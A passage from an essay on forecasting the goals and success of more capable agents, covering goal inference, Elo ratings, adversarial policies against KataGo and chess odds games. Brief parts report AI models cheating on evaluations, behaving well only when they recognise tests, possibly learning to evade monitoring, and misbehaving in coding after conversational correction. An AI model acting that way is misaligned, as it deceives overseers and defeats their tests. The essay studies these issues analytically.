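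Both conditions were easy to meet for Deep Blue, because a programmer can define checkmate in a few lines. Bostrom thought it would likewise be easier to build a machine that only counts the grains of sand on Boracay than one with human-like values. Developers of language models rarely write a goal into the program. Instead, they reward certain behavior in training. If Gray Swan is right about where cheating comes from, a developer can know exactly which check they rewarded the model for passing and still not know what it learned to pursue.

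A goal that designers built in correctly may also change later. Bostrom described an agent that loses good deals because its partners doubt it will keep its promises. To win their trust, it might make promise-keeping one of its final goals and let them verify the change. A forecaster who relied on the original specification would not expect the agent to keep a promise that worked against its original goals.

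If an agent was made from an existing mind, a forecaster can use knowledge of that mind to infer what the agent wants. Bostrom called this predictability through inheritance. His example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. That person's friends would already know much about what the emulation cares about, including many things no designer would think to write down. The inference assumes that copying and later enhancements preserved the person's motives, and Bostrom warned that either could corrupt them. Li and colleagues' tests of rule-breaking gave mixed results for successive models, which suggests that looser shared ancestry is weaker evidence.

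Bostrom also hoped to predict agents from instrumental reasons that many final goals share, so that a forecaster would not need to find out an agent's final goal.

### The intentional stance

People seldom know one another's design, and they work out what others want mainly from how those others act. Dennett called the everyday method the intentional stance, in which one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs and purpose. Then one expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with the design stance and the physical stance. To predict when an alarm clock will ring in a bedroom, one can take the design stance, assume that the clock works as its makers intended, and check what time the owner set. Predicting what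 it will do in liquid helium requires the physical stance, in which one applies the laws of nature to its parts.

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) applied the intentional stance to chess computers, which were already too complex for their designers to predict from the program. An opponent could predict the computer's move better by working out which move was best, given the rules and the aim of the game. Dennett saw that this would fail when the opponent was worse than the computer at finding the best move, which is the case Vinge's principle covers. The stance can still support a forecast of the outcome, provided the forecaster has the agent's goal right.

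Dennett's rule for ascribing goals is to start with the desires the agent ought to have. For a person, these are survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, and a few others. Ascribing a bizarre or harmful desire requires a special explanation. Even someone who has never studied mice can predict that if a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, it will go for the cheese.

Suppose we predict that a mouse will flee from a cat, but it runs towards the cat instead. It may not have noticed the cat, it may have young hidden nearby, or it may be deranged. Dennett observed that when such a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the agent knew or how it weighs its goals, and question its rationality only later. That order is sensible for mice and people, but it is a policy for choosing among explanations that all fit what the mouse did.

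Dennett acknowledged that ascribing beliefs and desires is circular, since we infer a creature's beliefs from its actions by assuming its desires, and its desires from its actions by assuming its beliefs. He relied on the creature's survival needs, regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well to constrain these inferences. Survival needs are much less help with an artificial mind, which, as Bostrom argued, need not care about food, injury or offspring.

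### One record, many goals

Computer scientists have studied an exact version of this inference. A reward function gives a number to each thing an agent might do in each situation, and a policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. Reinforcement learning is used to search for a policy that earns a high reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the reward function from an observed policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out the large set of reward functions that would make it so.

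The same behaviour can fit many different goals. For example, a commuter crosses a river by bridge every day. The bridge takes 20 minutes and is free, while the tunnel takes 30 minutes and costs £3. The commuter may want to save time, save money or avoid tunnels, and any of these goals, or any mixture of them, would make the bridge the best choice. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all choices equally good. An observer who doesn't know which explanation is right can still predict tomorrow's crossing, but can't predict what the commuter will do if the bridge starts to charge £5.

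Ng and Russell suggested preferring the candidate rewards under which the observed policy outperforms worse ones by the widest margin. This rule of thumb gives a definite answer, but it could be wrong, since the real commuter might be almost indifferent between the two routes.

### A perfect planner and a perfectly self-defeating one

The commuter at least chooses the best route for whatever they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption, because people make mistakes, and make them systematically. They described an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy π, with all its skill and all its biases:

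p(R) = π

An observer who knows the agent's whole policy must still divide it into a planner and a reward. Any reward fits the policy, because one can always suppose a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not remove such tricks under Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. A program that contains a sensible planner and reward needs only a few more instructions to compute the policy π from them and then output a planner that follows π regardless of reward, paired with a reward of zero. With a few different instructions, it can output an agent whose only reward is for doing whatever π prescribes. These pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible one.

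There is also a pair with the opposite goal. Let −p be a planner that does with any reward what p does with the reverse of it, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If −p also has the reverse of the original reward, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If a planner p always finds the best action for its reward, −p always finds the worst. For example, a chess player might have three possible moves and a reward R of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

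| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Average R | Average −R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Exchange queens | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Retreat | 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The perfect planner wants to win, so it chooses the move with the highest average R, which is to attack. The self-defeating planner wants to lose but always chooses the worst move for that goal, the one with the lowest average −R. Attacking has the lowest, at −0.7, so it attacks too. The two planners make the same move in every position and win the same games. Their descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so neither is noticeably simpler.

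A forecaster who keeps each pair together will not go wrong, because both pairs predict that the player will win. The error comes from combining the goal from one pair with the ability from the other. For example, a forecaster who assumes that the player wants to lose and is good at getting what they want will predict a loss instead of a win.

The division also matters when the agent's planning is about to improve, such as when a forecaster asks what a more capable successor will do. Someone who smokes a packet a day may want to stop but lack the self-control, or may want to smoke. Both explanations fit the behavior, but a drug that strengthened self-control would make only the first kind of smoker stop. Anyone who tries to act on the smoker's behalf faces the same ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a discouraging theorem for the case where the reward could be anything. Whatever a helper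 does, there is some possible reward under which the helper will fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The reversal is algebra and needs only a programming language in which a minus sign takes little space. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the pair people would find sensible is more complex than the senseless ones, but this is less certain, and they present it as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to include their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to specify the size of such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann also granted that one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest to write.

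Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as nearly rational, and that nobody can learn these "normative assumptions" from behaviour alone. Dennett's advice to begin by treating the agent as rational is one of them. Natural selection gives no reason to prefer it to the reversed pair, since a mouse that wanted to starve and always defeated its own goals would eat the same cheese and leave as many offspring as a rational mouse that wanted to eat.

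### Ten coins

It might seem safer to establish the agent's capability first, from how remarkable its results are, and turn to its goal afterwards. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a way to do the measuring. One ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and finds the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is then

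power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes represents 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

Suppose an agent leaves ten coins in a row, all showing heads. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, which we can count as equally likely if nobody had arranged them. The agent's power depends on what it was trying to do:

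| What the agent wanted | Arrangements at least as good | Power |
|---|---|---|
| As many heads as possible | 1 | 10 bits |
| All the coins alike | 2 | 9 bits |
| Heads on the first coin | 512 | 1 bit |
| As many tails as possible | 1,024 | 0 bits |

The coins are the same in every row, but they are the best possible result for the agent in the first row and the worst possible for the agent in the last. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that a mind did not want the exact jumble of heads and tails that 30 tosses produced. If it did, the result scores 30 bits, because chance would produce it about once in a billion attempts.

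Nobody can calculate an agent's capability from its results without supplying a preference ordering. Elo ratings of chess skill depend on one too, though this is easy to miss because everyone agrees on what counts as a win. The first two premises of a forecast are therefore not independent. Someone who sees the row of heads and starts to doubt that the agent wanted heads should also start to doubt that it is any good at arranging coins.

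Yudkowsky proposed using some of the evidence to infer the agent's preferences and some to infer its power, then checking whether the two together predict anything new. The gain in accuracy has to exceed the complexity that the extra hypothesis adds. Specifying one particular jumble of 30 coins takes 30 bits, so the hypothesis that an agent wanted that jumble takes as many bits to state as it saves in describing the coins. The hypothesis that the agent wants heads is short, and it also predicts how the agent will leave the next 30 coins.

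Readers found other ways the number of bits can fail to reflect the agent's ability. One noted that the measure leaves out how many attempts the agent made. Someone with no skill who tosses ten coins 1,024 times has a 63 percent chance of getting ten heads at least once. Another pointed out that a 10-bit result can be evidence against an agent's presence. If the only agent that could have been at work would certainly have achieved 100 bits, a result of 10 bits suggests that it was not there.

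### Changing the circumstances

A forecaster who can watch the agent succeed repeatedly under different conditions is much better off. Suppose the tunnel is now free, and using the bridge instead is worth between £0 and £16 to the commuter. If the commuter pays a bridge toll of £8, the bridge is worth more than £8 to them. If they then refuse a toll of £12, it is worth between £8 and £12. A toll of £10, followed by one of £9 or £11, narrows the value to a £1 range. Four tests are enough to narrow sixteen possible £1 ranges to one, and five would be enough for thirty-two. If roadworks then made the tunnel the faster route, the commuter's choice would help the forecaster distinguish a wish to save time from a dislike of tunnels.

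Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar result for reward functions in general. They first set aside differences that do not affect choices, such as whether a win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½, or as 2 and 1. If an observer can choose the environments in which to watch the agent, the number needed to identify its reward grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε the permitted error. In a simple maze, their method far outperformed methods that used a single environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also used many tasks, to try to infer a reward that carries over to new ones.

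Under stronger assumptions, two environments can be enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers an agent that chooses partly at random but takes better actions more often, so how often it takes each action shows how strongly it prefers one to another. Observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments typically determines its reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to several agents that share a reward but act in different environments, and suggests that observing one agent as it adapts to changed conditions would also work. It also notes that people do not follow the idealised model.

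That concession matters because all these methods require knowledge of how the agent turns its reward into actions. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour too complex to capture fully in practice. The reversed pair that Armstrong and Mindermann described behaves like the original in every environment, so varying the environment will not rule it out. New circumstances can eliminate rival goals once the observer has made some assumption about the planner.

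If an agent is not about to change, a forecaster may need only a record of what its past actions led to. Arbital suggests that if a short description covers those consequences, the forecaster can treat it as the agent's goal and predict similar consequences. A spectator who has watched a stranger beat many opponents from many openings can expect another win without knowing whether the stranger is skilled and trying to win or is trying to lose and failing.

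### Agents that model their observers

The stranger at the chessboard has no reason to care what the spectator concludes. An agent that does care may act differently once no one is watching, in which case its observed behavior is evidence about the goal it wants to display.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it 80 percent likely that an agent has its assigned goal rather than some other goal. Suppose also that an agent with the assigned goal always behaves well in tests, while an agent with another goal behaves well half the time when it doesn't recognise the test. After ten good results, if the tests went unrecognised, the odds in favour of the assigned goal rise from 4:1 to 4,096:1 (4 × 2^10), a probability of 99.98 percent. If an agent with another goal recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the ten results are equally likely either way, and the probability stays at 80 percent.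 If it recognises nine tests in ten, it behaves well 95 percent of the time, and the probability rises only to about 87 percent.

More testing of the same kind therefore helps little against an agent that can tell when it is being tested, and a less capable forecaster will probably struggle to design a test that the agent won't recognise. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models are aware of monitoring and that training may inadvertently teach them to evade it. Observers also miss behaviour that the agent hasn't hidden. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

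An agent's conduct can similarly mislead a forecaster if it differs from one kind of work to another. The Decoder reported that after Anthropic's researchers tried to correct their cheating model with further training on human feedback, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. Someone who had tested it only in conversation would have wrongly expected it to behave well when programming.

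## How large must the capability gap be, and over whom?

A forecaster who knows what an agent wants must still judge whether the agent can get it. People often express the premise that it can by calling the agent "smarter", without saying than whom. Three comparisons matter here. The first is with the task, such as whether a driver is skilled enough for the city's streets. The second is with an opponent, such as whether a chess player is better than the person across the board. The third is with the forecaster, who may be better or worse at driving or chess than the person whose results are being forecast.

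### The task, the opponent and the forecaster

By Vinge's principle, an agent's moves are unpredictable because the agent is more capable than the forecaster. That advantage over the forecaster doesn't help the agent reach its goal. Suppose the airport passenger has driven a taxi in the same city for twenty years. The passenger can now predict most of the friend's turns, but is as confident of arriving as before. The friend has to drive well enough to get through the city, but doesn't have to drive better than the passenger.

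An agent can also be far more able than the forecaster and still fail. A brilliant cryptographer who has one attempt at guessing a random twenty-digit number will almost certainly get it wrong. A grandmaster who plays a modern chess engine will almost certainly not win, and a beginner can forecast this without understanding a single move by either side. The combinations look like this in chess:

| Game | Spectator | Can the spectator predict the moves? | Can the spectator predict the result? |
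|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster against club player | Beginner | Seldom | Yes, the grandmaster wins |
| Grandmaster against chess engine | Beginner | Seldom | Yes, the grandmaster doesn't win |
| Grandmaster against an equal | Beginner | Seldom | No |
| Club player against a child who has just learned the rules | Grandmaster | Often | Yes, the club player wins |

A large gap over the forecaster can even make the result harder to predict. The weak spectator in *Belief in Intelligence* can't tell from the moves whether Kasparov or Mr. G is better, and has to learn this some other way. One commenter pointed to Kasparov's record of beating ordinary masters as good evidence that he would do so again. For a task without an opponent, such as driving to the airport, the equivalent evidence is how often the driver has made the trip successfully.

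These comparisons are easy to confuse because in the usual examples, such as a world champion, the agent is better than both the spectator and the opponent. An argument that a machine is smarter than the people forecasting its behaviour supports only the conclusion that its moves will surprise them. Predicting that it will succeed requires separate evidence that it can do the task and overcome any opponents, who may be much more capable than the forecasters.

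### What an Elo rating predicts

Chess players measure the gap between opponents with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's rating goes up after results better than the ratings predicted and down after worse ones. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the weaker player's is about 0.09. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two scores by ten.

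The Elo formula uses only the two players' ratings, not the forecaster's. If Kasparov is rated 200 points above his opponent, his expected score is 0.76 whether the forecaster is a beginner or a grandmaster.

An expected score is not the same as a chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. A player who averages 0.76 might win 76 games in 100 and lose 24, or might win 52, draw 48 and lose none. In general, for an expected score s of at least one half, the chance of winning lies between 2s − 1, if the player never loses, and s, if there are no draws:

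| Rating lead | Expected score | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 0.76 | 52% | 76% |
| 400 points | 0.91 | 82% | 91% |
| 800 points | 0.99 | 98% | 99% |

Strong chess players draw often, so a forecaster who reads an expected score of 0.76 as a 76 percent chance of a win may be much too confident. The player might still be very unlikely to lose, which would make "Kasparov will not lose" a far safer forecast than "Kasparov will win".

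In a game without draws, we can turn the formula around to find the lead needed for a given probability p of winning:

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

To have a 90 percent chance of winning a single game, a player needs a lead of about 380 Elo points. A 99 percent chance requires about 800 points, and a 99.9 percent chance about 1,200. In a longer contest, a smaller lead gives the same chance of winning, because luck tends to even out. A player with a 200-point lead wins a single game 76 percent of the time, but wins a first-to-three match about 91 percent of the time.

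These figures become unreliable for very large gaps. Players hundreds of points apart seldom meet, so their ratings depend mostly on a chain of games against players in between. The formula assumes that the ratios of expected scores multiply along the chain.

Other assumptions fit the games between near-equals about as well. Elo originally used a bell curve, which also gives an expected score of 0.76 for a 200-point lead. But at 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is about 0.002 with the bell curve and 0.01 with the formula above. At 1,200 points, the two estimates differ by a factor of about ninety.

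Accidents also limit how far the formula can be trusted. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 100,000 games. But if illness, a faulty clock or a slip of the hand costs even the strongest player one game in 500, that player's chance of winning can't exceed 99.8 percent, however large the gap in skill. When the gap is so large that accidents cause most of the stronger player's losses, a forecaster learns more by estimating how often accidents happen than by getting a more exact rating.

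### When the forecaster cannot suggest anything better

A more capable agent can still make mistakes that a weaker forecaster can predict. Suppose someone loses nine chess games in ten to a friend, but has noticed that the friend always brings out the queen too early. The weaker player can predict this mistake and name a better move.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a stronger kind of superiority that excludes this. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a forecaster if, within a given domain, its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one the forecaster can think of. It is epistemically efficient if the forecaster can't predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. An efficient agent may still make mistakes, but the forecaster can't systematically predict them.

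Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* gives the example of a chess engine. Without a computer's help, people can no longer find any systematic difference between the engine's moves and the moves that lead to winning.

Efficiency is useful because it sets a lower limit on the agent's chance of success. Suppose the airport passenger knows a road that would give the friend an 80 percent chance of arriving in time. If the friend wants only to arrive in time and is instrumentally efficient relative to the passenger, the passenger should put the chance at 80 percent or more. The friend may take a different road, but only if it is at least as good. Knowing only that the friend is the better driver doesn't justify that estimate, because a better driver might still habitually take the ring road at rush hour.

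Efficiency also rules out predicting that the agent will fail by overlooking something the forecaster has noticed. A passenger who sees a sign warning of a closed bridge and knows a way around it shouldn't expect an efficient driver to get stuck there.

The lower limit is only as high as the best strategy the forecaster can name. A beginner can't name a strategy that gives Mr. G a good chance against Kasparov, so knowing that Mr. G is efficient relative to the beginner barely helps the beginner predict the result. Kasparov may also be efficient relative to the beginner, and he and Mr. G can't both win. Arbital compares an efficient agent to a time machine that finds the actions leading to a chosen outcome, but likewise warns that this metaphor is a poor guide to how powerful the agent is.

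Efficiency is also specific to a domain. A reader of Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* objected that it seemed to alternate between discussing extremely powerful machines and machines that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The distinction matters because a forecaster can't infer from a machine's brilliance at one task that it will avoid obvious mistakes at another. Even within a single game, an agent may be far better than people in most positions and worse in a few.

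### When strength goes in a circle

An Elo rating represents a player's strength with one number, so if Ann is rated above Bill and Bill above Carol, the Elo formula must favour Ann over Carol. Strength that works this way is called transitive. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

Games of skill can contain similar cycles. Suppose Ann's aggressive style beats Bill 70 percent of the time, Bill's patient defence beats Carol 70 percent of the time, and Carol's counterattacks beat Ann 70 percent of the time. If they play each other equally often, each wins half of their games, so their ratings end up equal. The formula then gives everyone an expected score of 0.5 in every game, although the true figure is always 0.7 or 0.3. More games will not correct the ratings. The forecaster has to look at the two players' record against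 each other.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, asked how common such cycles are. They pictured a game's strategies arranged in the shape of a spinning top, where height represents a strategy's overall strength and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of about that strength. A few strategies at the bottom lose to almost everything. Losing that consistently takes skill, as suicide chess shows. The shape is widest in the middle, where many styles of play beat some rivals and lose to others. It narrows again towards the best play, where the outcome depends mostly on skill and little on style.

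"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a very large number of Go strategies at middling skill levels can beat one another in a cycle. Suppose a large group of numbered Go players has agreed on a table of who should beat whom. Each player signals their number with their early moves, placing stones in a pattern that doesn't yet decide the game. Both players then look up the result in the table, and the designated loser lets the other win. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so it can contain a cycle that includes every player.

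The length of the cycle depends on how much the players can signal before one of them can no longer win or lose. Tic-tac-toe allows a cycle of 47 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues showed that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000.

These strategies are artificial and weak, and no one trying to win would use them, so the proof doesn't show that ratings will mislead someone forecasting a game between serious players. It also doesn't show that cycles become rare among the strongest strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that as a hypothesis and supported it by analysing strategies from nine real games. If they are right, a single rating should predict experts' results better than those of mediocre players, and a forecaster would have little reason to worry about cycles involving a superhuman program.

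### The weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began testing it for weaknesses. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches possible continuations before choosing a move, and it plays better when it searches more.

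*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained specifically to defeat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could consult KataGo's network to estimate how KataGo would reply. Its training used about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

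An earlier adversary had won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. The new adversary, trained against the protected version, instead lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

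The adversary also beat KataGo without the added rule, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to outplay the best humans:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search improved KataGo's chances, but it was still not favoured to win. A search of ten million steps takes over an hour per move on powerful consumer hardware.

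The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. Most amateurs can beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. A forecaster who knew only that KataGo is much stronger than amateurs and that amateurs are stronger than the adversary would have been nearly certain that KataGo would beat the adversary. In fact, KataGo lost 97 percent of their games at 4,096 steps.

Wang and colleagues presented this as evidence against the idea that cycles are unimportant among highly capable players. One could reply that KataGo is not near the tip of the spinning top, since a strategy there would have no such weakness, but this defense makes the hypothesis less useful to a forecaster. KataGo had beaten strong players for years, and enthusiasts and professionals had studied its play, yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A forecaster could not have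 told from KataGo's long record of victories how close it was to unbeatable play.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

The attack has proved harder to defend against than the premature pass. KataGo's developer added positions based on the attack to its training, and the newer versions reliably beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against one of these versions at 4,096 steps.

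Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was the developer's continued training on positions from known attacks. Another put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo trained to resist it. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. They trained new adversaries against the finished programs, which searched 65,536 steps per move:

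| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three programs still lost to variations of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in a December 2023 version of KataGo. That version repeatedly gave away two stones for no good reason, and an adversary that exploited this won 91 percent of games at 512 search steps. The defences did have some effect, since after the nine rounds the program lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had seen. Another new adversary beat it 81 percent of the time at 512 steps, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

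Tseng and colleagues noted that people can understand the ring attack and easily teach novices to defend against it, so in some positions a novice who has been taught the defence can name a better move than KataGo will play. KataGo was far more capable than its human opponents without being instrumentally efficient relative to them, so we can't conclude that an agent is efficient just because it wins almost every game.

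KataGo is still a strong opponent for someone who plays ordinary Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human player, prepared to face it with a two-stone advantage. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quoted Shin as saying "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin won the series 2–1, although some analysts had thought a human might need as many as six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

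Knowing how the opponent prepared is therefore important for forecasting one of KataGo's games. An opponent who has trained against a copy of the program, or has learned from someone who did, may win despite being much weaker in general. The adversary also benefited because KataGo did not learn during their games. A person who lost to the same trick several times would probably start to watch for it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that would let a program adapt while an adversary is searching for weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates they report should not be applied to other kinds of agent.

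### Best performance and reliability

A forecaster needs to know how reliably an agent succeeds, which its best result may not reveal. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 percent of independent attempts at a task. In ten attempts, it has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once, but only about a six-in-a-million chance (0.3^10) of succeeding every time. Someone who saw only the best of the ten attempts might expect the next one to succeed, but it has a 70 percent chance of failing.

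An agent's best result is the right measure when it can try repeatedly and someone can recognise a success. A mathematician who makes nine failed attempts at a proof and then finds a correct one has solved the problem. The airport passenger has only one flight to catch, so the right measure there is the chance that this drive succeeds.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in AI models. Most people can easily answer its 544 questions, which require skills such as simple arithmetic, following instructions and understanding pictures. For one question, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question repeatedly.

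The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100 percent. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they scored 80.5 to 92.4 percent, with an average of about 86 percent.

Twelve representative models scored between 98.5 and 100 percent when a single success was enough, but between 18.6 and 92.4 percent when they had to succeed every time. A forecaster who compared only their best performances would have thought them almost equally capable.

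These results probably exaggerate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly in four tries. The exam is better evidence that good average performance can hide inconsistency than it is of everyday error rates.

Even a representative success rate doesn't fully determine how reliable an agent will be, because reliability also depends on whether the failures are spread across all kinds of task or concentrated in a few. Suppose an agent succeeds at 97 percent of tasks, and a user needs it to do the same kind of task thirty times without a mistake. If each attempt has an independent 3 percent chance of failure, the probability of thirty successes is 0.97^30, or about 40 percent. But if the agent always fails at 3 percent of the kinds of task and never fails at the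 rest, the probability is 97 percent before the user has seen it try, and one success is enough to predict the other twenty-nine.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Someone predicting whether a model will correctly count the objects in a photograph should therefore look at its record with pictures, even if its overall score is excellent.

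Concentrated failures matter less if the agent seldom encounters the situations that cause them. But an opponent who knows about those situations can create them on purpose, as the adversary did by luring KataGo into forming a ring. A forecast of KataGo's next game against that adversary should start from KataGo's 2.7 percent win rate against it at 4,096 search steps, however rarely KataGo loses to anyone else.

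## Does the stronger agent still win when it starts with less?

The adversary beat KataGo because it had trained to exploit one particular weakness. A weaker player can also beat a stronger one by starting from a better position. Chess players sometimes arrange this by giving odds, which means the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. The goal and the rules stay the same, so these games show how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill.

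### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a series of odds games against Stockfish 14, a chess engine far stronger than any person. titotal put the engine's Elo rating at 3549 and their own at about 1100. By the Elo formula, titotal's chance of winning from an equal position was 1 in 1.3 million. titotal thought the real chance was even smaller, about the same as that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

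Extra pieces made an enormous difference:

| Stockfish starts without | Games | Won by titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | 9 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 |
| A rook | about 50 | 1 |

titotal won at queen odds by playing safely and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. On that count titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 percent. Once all the knights and bishops had gone, it was 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

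Extra resources help a player less if they can't be used in time. Playing Stockfish with an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, even though a rook counts for only one point less than two bishops. The rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the lead by the time the rook could join in.

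titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources at which a task becomes too hard, however intelligent the agent. The samples are small, and nine wins in ten games would fit a true winning rate anywhere from about 56 to 99.7 percent. But even 56 percent is a very long way from 1 in 1.3 million.

### The wrong engine for the job

Many readers replied that Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent because it picks its moves assuming that the other side will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, nearly every continuation loses against best replies, so it has little reason to prefer one that would give an amateur trouble. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, had noticed that in endgames Stockfish's king often runs away from the other pieces because this delays checkmate by a few moves against perfect play. This makes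 the game much easier for a person who doesn't know how to force the win, since the king is no longer there to help defend.

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura is hundreds of points weaker than Stockfish at ordinary chess but seems to have been much better at playing without a queen. Another commenter described a series of online games in which Nakamura deliberately gave away his queen every time and still climbed to a rating of 2500 on chess.com, though the games were fast and giving up a queen during play is a slightly smaller handicap than starting without one. titotal had suspected that strong human players would do better than Stockfish at this, remarking that a grandmaster could choose traps that a particular amateur would fail to see.

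Readers also pointed out that Stockfish's developers test it in ordinary games, where one queen is rarely missing from an otherwise full board. It may have played badly because the positions were unfamiliar, because it chose moves as if titotal would reply perfectly, or both.

### Engines that learned to give odds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned chess mainly by playing against itself. Its developers first prepared it for odds games, in which it starts with fewer pieces, by using a setting called contempt that makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker. The first version to play without a queen performed at a rating of about 1800 in rapid games on the website Lichess, according to the project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. The engine played worse as the developers removed more pieces. According to the project's *The Leela Piece Odds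 Challenge* (2024), when a bishop was missing, the network seemed to play as though the bishop were still there.

In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, starting each game with an extra knight, beat Leela by 7 points to 3. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara had played through more than 250 games to prepare and followed five rules, including exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions simple and quiet. Navara won the first games comfortably, and Leela took all three of its points after he chose to play with less time on the clock.

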